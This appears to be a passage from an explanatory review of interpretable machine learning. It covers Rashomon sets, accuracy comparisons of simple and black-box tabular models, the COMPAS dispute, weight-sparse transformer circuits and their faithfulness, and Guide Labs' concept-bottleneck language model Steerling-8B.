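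A second version relies on distance instead. It requires every good complex model to have a simple model whose predictions are within some distance δ of its own. It also requires the losses of any two models to differ by at most K times the distance between them. If the best model has a loss of 0.20, K is 1 and δ is 0.03, the nearest simple model has a loss of at most 0.23, which puts it inside the set if the margin is 0.05. A set that extends further in every direction can contain a simple model even when the simple models are further apart.

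The conclusion depends mostly on the first condition, which is difficult to check. It fails, for example, if the outcome depends on complicated interactions that no short score can approximate. The margin also has to be acceptable to the lender. Even when the simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation.

Comparing standard models is an easier way to judge whether the search may succeed. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard methods, from logistic regression (a simple linear model) to large collections of trees, on the 38 data sets. Whenever the Rashomon ratio was large, the methods performed within about 5 percentage points of each other, but they sometimes performed similarly when it wasn't. A lender can therefore fit a few standard models and look for a points score if the simple ones do about as well as the complex ones. Similar performance is good evidence for a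 simple model, whether or not a large Rashomon ratio is the reason for it.

### How noise helps

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large because outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that a lender can't predict from the application form, such as the borrower losing a job the following year.

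Random noise in the outcomes can bring a simple model into the Rashomon set by narrowing the accuracy gap between it and a complex model. Suppose the complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and the simple one on 17%, and then 20% of the outcomes flip at random. The complex model is now wrong on 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26% of cases, and the simple one on 30.2%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 4.2, so the simple model is now in the Rashomon set if the margin is 5 points. In general, flipping a share ρ of the outcomes multiplies every such gap by 1 − 2ρ. In experiments on 12 data sets, flipping up to 25% of the outcomes generally increased the number of small trees in the set.

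The accuracy the lender gives up by choosing the simple model depends on the source of the noise. The complex model is still 7 points better at predicting what really happened if clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, but only 4.2 points better if the outcomes themselves are partly due to chance.

Semenova and colleagues also describe a longer route that involves the analyst:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case.
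2. Models then fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this by testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is close to that class's best model, so a still simpler model may do as well.

The team found the pattern in the fourth step on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions. But "best" means best in the simpler class. Only the held-out test in the third step can show that the simpler class matches the complex one, and with enough data the complex model may still perform better despite the noise. The paper acknowledges that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

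### How accurate simple models are

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, in 68,500 runs. The researchers conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data. An earlier study by five of them, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five GAMs with six traditional models and reached the same conclusion. Because the studies share researchers, their results aren't fully independent. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also introduced a GAM called IGANN.

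"No strict trade-off" means that an additive model can match or nearly match a black box. Microsoft's documentation for its EBM software reports results for predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The EBM scored 0.928, and XGBoost, a widely used black box that adds up many decision trees, scored 0.927. Logistic regression scored 0.907, so in this case replacing its straight lines with curves closed the whole gap with XGBoost.

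*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with each other. It tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 data sets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79, with four methods in both groups. EBMs ranked first at predicting numbers, as measured by R², the share of the variation that a model explains. A group that included IGANN and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were only slightly ahead by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

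The simplest models therefore seem to lose more accuracy when predicting a number. For yes-or-no decisions, a short score or tree may do nearly as well as an EBM. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the greedy method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues didn't test any black-box models, so their results can't show how far the best interpretable methods fall behind black boxes.

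That gap has probably grown since Kruschel and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2024, because tabular foundation models have improved quickly. These neural networks are trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. They then take a new data set as input and predict its missing outcomes without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets and found that foundation models were especially strong on the smaller ones. Combining several kinds of model gave the best results overall, but the combined model is even harder to interpret.

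In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 data sets and XGBoost averaged 0.828, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An EBM that only matches XGBoost would trail TabPFN by a similar amount. Newer models do better. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest model ranks first on all eight benchmarks it was entered in, narrowly ahead of TabPFN-3.5. Researchers know little about how such models reach their predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). A lender who wants the most accurate model now has to give up more readability than the older comparisons suggest, though the score may improve by only a few hundredths.

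### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates.

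Both sides could be right, because the two measures of fairness conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in the first and 40 in the second. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who didn't reoffend. In the second it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is 27% of those who didn't reoffend. The arithmetic is the same for a points score and a secret formula, so making a model simple doesn't settle the dispute.

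Simplicity did matter in a second dispute, over whether courts needed COMPAS at all. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a linear model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time on the Broward data, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A team that included Rudin found a short list of rules with similar accuracy. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The comparison somewhat favours the simple models, because researchers fitted them to data from the same county.

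Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as having 137 inputs, but Equivant said that its risk score uses only six. If so, COMPAS may be fairly simple, but defendants still can't check it because it is secret. Semenova and colleagues also list the COMPAS data among their noisier data sets, which had larger Rashomon sets than the cleaner ones, consistent with the argument about noise.

### Whether people use simple models better

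A model that is easy to read doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight variables. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The models gave the same predictions in every condition, so any difference in results came from what people saw.

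People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

The participants were not property experts and had only a short time with the model. By contrast, the doctors who spotted the asthma problem had medical knowledge and were checking the model itself rather than making a series of predictions. Simple models may therefore help experts find faults before deployment, even if they don't help people catch individual errors afterwards.

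### Why this doesn't carry over to images and language

All of these models need inputs that mean something on their own. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and an additive model would have a curve for each. People would learn almost nothing from reading these curves, because the brightness of one pixel is barely related to what is in the picture. If the camera moves slightly, a cat's ear falls on different pixels, which have different curves.

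The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words as well as the words themselves. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so an additive model of word counts gives them the same score. Adding a term for every pair or longer sequence of words would soon make the model far too long to read.

The Rashomon argument also fails for images and text. It depends on there being a simple model close to each good complex one, and no short score on raw pixels comes close to a good image classifier. Semenova and colleagues warn that the small trees they used to measure Rashomon sets may not suit image data. Noise can shrink the gap between simple and complex models, but image labels contain little of it because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. The next word in a text is much less predictable, but larger language models have kept doing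 better on held-out text, so analysts have no reason to switch to a simpler class of model.

A points score could classify birds from variables such as "has a red beak". But a neural network would have to compute those variables from an image's pixels, and the score wouldn't explain how the network did so.

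## Language models with mostly zero weights

A language model needs a large neural network, but its designers can limit the connections within it. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every number in the hidden state. In a weight-sparse model, training sets most of the weights to exactly zero. A zero weight passes nothing on, so researchers can leave that connection out of a diagram of the model, and what remains may be small enough to follow by hand.

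The main work on such models comes from OpenAI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

### Training on a budget of weights

Most of the OpenAI models have eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. At each training step, the optimiser adjusts every weight to lower the loss, as usual. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

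Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which only two may be nonzero. If the optimiser leaves them at 0.80, −0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, the program keeps 0.80 and −0.30, the two largest in magnitude, and sets the others to zero. The optimiser still calculates how changing the two zeros would affect the loss. If the next step moves the third weight from 0 to 0.35 and leaves the second at −0.30, the program keeps the third and sets the second to zero. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

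The budget for nonzero weights starts at the full matrix and usually shrinks steadily over the first half of training. The program also zeroes about three quarters of the activations at each point in the network, keeping the largest. One part of the model, a table with a score for every pair of consecutive tokens, stays dense. It has about 4.2 million entries, but its meaning is simple, and it records which token tends to follow which so the sparse weights don't need to encode this.

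Limiting the number of nonzero weights favors hidden states that are easier to read. In the earlier example, rotating the features "French" and "question" by 45 degrees made the hidden state harder to read without changing the loss. But after the rotation, a neuron needs two nonzero weights to read "French" instead of one. Under a fixed limit, another weight in the matrix must then be set to zero, which will usually raise the loss. Superposition also uses more nonzero weights, because reading an overlapping direction generally takes several.

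Keeping most weights at zero doesn't remove superposition completely. Gao and colleagues found that their models still spread some concepts over a few parts that also have other functions, especially in harder tasks.

### Cutting a model down to a circuit

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. In others, it must choose between "in" and a colon in a loop, or use a file's name to decide whether the program should open the file for reading or writing.

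For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that can do it. A node is a single neuron, one of the numbers inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one number and writes one number makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

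The program gives each node i a mask value τᵢ and changes its activation xᵢ as follows:

xᵢ stays the same if τᵢ > 0, and becomes μᵢ otherwise

where μᵢ is the node's average activation over the training text. The model's weights stay fixed while the program adjusts the mask values to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

A switch that is either on or off has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It then searches for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The results depend heavily on the program's settings, so the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

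Sparse models had circuits with roughly 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models with a similar loss on the training text. The ratio was about the same at every target task loss.

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task with every other node fixed at its average. It is necessary if the model fails with only the circuit's nodes fixed at their averages. The OpenAI circuits passed both tests. The necessity test would have revealed any backups outside the circuit.

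Using averages from all kinds of code also finds nodes that activation patching would miss. In the set-or-string task, for example, patching would miss the nodes that carry the variable's name, because both prompts in a pair use the same name. But the team acknowledges that its circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, a circuit must still perform the task when a researcher replaces an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes during training, not only the average, or swaps two activations that have the same description.

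### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main step uses an attention head, which computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at every position so far. The head multiplies the query by each key and turns the products into shares that add up to 1, with larger products getting much larger shares. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

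The circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
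4. The copied number raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

In a made-up example, the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98%, of the attention, so the head outputs about 0.98 after a double mark and −0.98 after a single one.

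To check the claim that the query is constant, the team fixed it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they silenced the head's output, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect simplification.

The circuit's two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. The others presumably serve other behaviours. One node in the circuit keeps its meaning across the whole training set. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as a good example and says not all nodes are as consistent.

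### Predicting a failure from a circuit

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit computes an average to do this, although it appears to count open brackets. Certain numbers in the hidden state mark each open bracket, and an attention head that attends equally to every token averages those numbers. A second head compares the average with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

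Suppose the threshold is 0.07. In 20 tokens of code, a nested list with two open brackets gives an average of 0.10 and a simple list with one gives 0.05, so the model correctly closes the first with two brackets and the second with one. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list should make the model wrongly close the list with two.

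Both predictions held in the unpruned model. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors that they had not used to find it. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. This gives some reason to hope that researchers can learn about dense models from sparse ones, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

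To keep the description short, the team manually removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the removed parts have another 1,217, so the team thinks it would be hard to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

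In a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and copy the type. Gao and colleagues call this account partial. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

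### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero gives smaller circuits but a worse language model. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them, and in the OpenAI experiments it had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

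The team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a challenge.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fastest at multiplying whole blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for that, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the fast units would spend most of their time multiplying by zero. If a chip processes the zeros, a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 takes as much computation to run as a dense model with 1,000 times as many nonzero weights.

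Training also requires the full matrices, because the program has to update every weight to find the largest few before it discards the rest. Gao and colleagues list several ways that better software could reduce these inefficiencies. But they argue that even specially built chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to route each weight separately takes up space.

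They therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. In a forum post with the paper's title, Leo Gao (2025) hopes instead for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a model could help researchers develop a general theory of how these systems work. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method, but accepts it "because it makes the circuits really clean". SAEs make activations sparse, but their features can still have many weak interactions. With sparse weights, a researcher can see that most direct connections are absent.

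### Bridges to dense models

If a sparse model could be made to compute in the same way as an existing dense one, researchers could study the sparse model and apply what they learn to the other. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, small translators that they trained together with the sparse model. Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder f turns the dense model's hidden state h^d into the sparse model's hidden state h^s, and a decoder g does the reverse. Part of the training loss measures the translation errors:

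error of f(h^d) as an estimate of h^s + error of g(h^s) as an estimate of h^d

Even when the bridges translate well, the two models may do different things with the same information. The program therefore also makes hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that the hybrid predicts the same next token as the dense model. A four-layer transformer has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each block, but the program trains only on runs that switch once.

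The team tested the bridges on two behaviours of a four-layer dense model. For a double-quoted string, they changed one number in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change made it treat "return True" more like "while True", which must be followed by a colon, but the effect was weaker.

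These edits show that the dense model uses the directions found with the bridges, but not that it has the same circuit. The team calls the results preliminary.

A later method brings sparse weights to a dense model without training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A × B. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs through A and write to a few outputs through B. Researchers can then prune these units as they would prune neurons.

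Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights. They compared the result with a sparse model that they had trained from scratch:

| | Converted GPT-2 Small | Sparse model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 20.6 million tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

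On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, or even improved it, while the converted model's circuits passed that test. The comparison favours conversion in that the token count leaves out GPT-2's original training. It is also weak evidence about OpenAI's very sparse models, since about 32% of the weights here were nonzero. But it suggests that researchers can get some of the benefit of sparse weights after training. The method also worked on single matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters, where it needed fewer edges than a transcoder to reach similar results.

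### Fewer edges or fewer parts

Counting edges can exaggerate how much simpler a sparse circuit is. If ten neurons each take the same ten inputs, a dense model has 100 edges between the inputs and the neurons. A sparse model with 10% of those weights has 10 edges, but a person still has to understand ten neurons.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that removing weights from image-recognition transformers thinned out the connections everywhere but did not make the models' decisions depend on fewer parts. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained models, then retrained them briefly to recover some of the lost accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, had about a third as many weights after 70% removal and a ninth as many after 90% removal. The average circuit originally contained 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes, and this share rose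 slightly in both cases.

Zhang's result may not apply to models that are sparse during most of their training, because training can adapt those models to the limit. Drori's (2026) replication of the OpenAI work, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, provides better evidence on this point. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple children's stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes. On two tasks involving pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting edges, though it varies with the task.

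### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori also found that the small circuits looked interpretable, then tested whether they were faithful to the model. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and continues with "she". Drori replaced this with a nonsense task whose right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning program still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but the program should not have been able to find a small circuit for something the model had never learned to do.

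The program can make the circuit behave differently from the full model by deleting some nodes and keeping others. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 3 to the logit for "is" and another subtracts 3. In the full model, they cancel out. If the program keeps the first node and deletes the second, the circuit predicts "is", although the full model never would.

Even circuits for real tasks did not always work as the model did. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly back to the person's name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every word and relied on values that were large only for names, so a researcher who studied that circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

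Drori showed that such differences can affect predictions about new inputs. The prompts in this task had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct continuation was the pronoun for the first person. The program pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method gives the right pronoun when the prompt has two men or two women. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must mostly have used the first method.

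Drori ran the program 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits were almost always wrong on the new prompts because they used the method that the model did not use. In theory, several circuits can pass the same test, but here they also gave different predictions of what the model would do next.

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Suppose the full hidden state has length 10 and twenty nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2. After rescaling, that direction has a strength of 2 / 10 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only two of those nodes and its hidden state has length 0.5, the strength is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so two nodes appear to have more effect than twenty did. When Drori held the rescaling at its original level, circuits of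 the same accuracy became much larger. This made them generalise more like the full model in a large network but less like it in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution. Zhang uses a similar constraint, and found that comparisons without it make the circuits of pruned models look smaller than they should.

The OpenAI team fixed deleted nodes at their averages, while Drori mostly set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have taken about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The size of the faithfulness problem in the original circuits is therefore uncertain. The bracket circuit has the best support, since predictions based on it held in the full model. The 16-fold average has less support because it depends on the pruning program for all 20 tasks.

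Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A sparse model could have simple mechanisms even if the pruning program sometimes reports the wrong ones. Drori proposes developing a pruning method that passes a good test of faithfulness, then checking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits. One commenter on the post suggests deleting random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the unused nodes during pruning, so that the program can't rely on a convenient combination of deletions.

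### What single weights do

Researchers can also study a sparse model without extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero in the full model and recorded where its predictions changed in a large sample of text. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from".

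To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule said it mattered. They then did the opposite, keeping it only where the rule said it didn't matter. Each time they measured how much of the damage the remaining uses of the weight prevented:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight kept where the rule applies) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

The inverse is the same calculation with the weight kept only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 when the weight is kept only where the rule applies, the recovery is 90%. If it rises by 0.0008 when the weight is kept only where the rule does not apply, the inverse is 20%. The rule then scores 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. No rule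 may apply to more than half of the text, so a random rule would score no more than about 0.5.

The strictest measure rescored each rule on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
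| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The conference version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

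Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, and this evidence doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation, counting the zeros, but in a model that is 99% zeros, that would be true even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. The weights that matter more to the model's predictions pass the strict test more often, at a rate of roughly a quarter.

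The method can reveal detail that would be missed by describing a neuron only by what makes it fire. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, three reduce the neuron's activity for verbs of thought, such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation.

Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the model does with it. The rules can also express only some kinds of conditions, which can make an understandable weight seem uninterpretable. One weight in the OpenAI quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its rule could use only the current token, since the same mark can open or close a string. It scored 0.83 when the rule could also use the previous eight tokens. No rule in this system can express a condition about meaning, such as whether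 a phrase refers to a person, so weights that depend on such a condition would count as uninterpretable.

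## Language models that route predictions through named concepts

After training a model with sparse weights, people still have to work out what each part means. In a concept bottleneck, people choose and name some of those meanings in advance. Given a photograph of a bird, the network might first estimate how likely it is that the bird has a "red beak" and "striped wings", then use those two numbers to calculate a score for each species.

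Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. People can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any concept that is wrong. For example, if the model wrongly labels a bird's yellow beak as red, a birdwatcher can set "red beak" to zero and get a new prediction. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters.

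### Concept leakage

A concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes. Suppose two species both have red beaks. If training rewards the network for naming the right species, it may learn to output 0.95 for one species' beak and 0.85 for the other's. A person would read both numbers as "yes", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The explanation then attributes the prediction to the red beak, when it actually depended on information about the species hidden in the value. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021.

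Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) write in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that concept bottlenecks often leak and lose accuracy. Their method penalises the information that the concepts carry about the input, while preserving what the task needs. This improved results across six kinds of concept bottleneck and three benchmarks. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises leakage directly. Its method cut measured leakage by about 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and roughly halved the error in the concept estimates.

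As a stricter safeguard, Koh and colleagues trained the concept estimator separately and gave the final predictor the correct concepts during its training, so the prediction loss could not alter the estimates. But a predictor that receives only concepts cannot use any information missing from the concept list. A hundred attributes may be enough to identify a bird, but no list of that length could determine the next word of an arbitrary text.

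### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs therefore needed a much longer list, and training text with labels from it. Madsen and colleagues describe how they made both with a system called Atlas:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million chunks of text, each usually a few sentences long. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and further steps merged near-duplicates.
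3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, such as "academic and commercial publishing", but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

The automatic labels are noisy. A language model rated how well they fitted chunks that the labelling model had not seen in training, and the average score was 2.94 on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central. People who rated samples from the earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did, so the model's scores may be slightly too low.

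Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in chunks labelled with a given concept. The lists covered 100 concepts. Participants named each list and rated its coherence. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them.

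These results suggest that the names generally fit the text, although the study tested only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. They can't show that Steerling uses the concepts in the same sense, because the study tested only the labels. To check Steerling itself, Guide Labs had a language model judge whether the tokens a concept promotes most match its name. This measure, called known concept alignment, averaged 3.77 out of 5 in the final base model.

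### From the hidden state to the logit

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masks, which are placeholders for missing tokens, and fills in the position where it is most confident. It repeats this until the block is full, then starts another. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts often span several tokens, and partly because the model learns during training to represent missing information with masks.

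The transformer computes a hidden state h for each position as usual. Two small networks, called heads, then read it. The known head gives each labelled concept a probability kᵢ, and the unknown head gives each of 101,196 unlabelled concepts a probability uⱼ. The unlabelled concepts have no assigned meaning, so training determines what they represent. Every concept also has a learned direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The model computes

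k̂ = the sum of kᵢ × Kᵢ over the known concepts

û = the sum of uⱼ × Uⱼ over the unknown concepts

ε = h − k̂ − û

The last term is the residual channel. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the logit of a token y splits into three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

For a made-up example with two dimensions, let h be (1, 2) and let the output weights for the token "lease" be (2, 1):

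| Part | Activation | Direction | Added to the hidden state | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| Known: cooking | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.2 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Total | | | (1, 2) | 4.0 |

Setting "tenancy law" to zero and holding the other rows fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2.7. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, so a person has at most 160 concepts to look through.

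The breakdown is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. Random concepts with random directions would also give an exact breakdown, but the residual would probably account for most of the prediction. The explanation is useful only if training makes the concepts meaningful and makes the prediction depend on them.

### Four losses and a schedule

Guide Labs trains the transformer and the concept heads together, using the sum of four losses.

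The **language-modelling loss** measures how well the model predicts the masked tokens. Training also randomly removes some of the residual so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

The **concept loss** compares the known head's output with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't identify the relevant tokens, so the program computes the chance that the concept appears at least once:

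1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the head gives a concept a probability of 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, the concept's probability for the whole chunk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The head can therefore learn on its own which tokens express the concept.

The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown head to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. The **independence loss** penalises correlations between the known and unknown contributions, to discourage the unknown head from duplicating labelled concepts.

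These losses don't fully prevent leakage, because the language-modelling loss can still cause the known concepts to carry extra information. Guide Labs adapts Koh's safeguard by using teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces the known head's estimates with the correct labels before the model makes its prediction. The probability of replacement falls from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It can't stay at 1 because the finished model has to use its own estimates.

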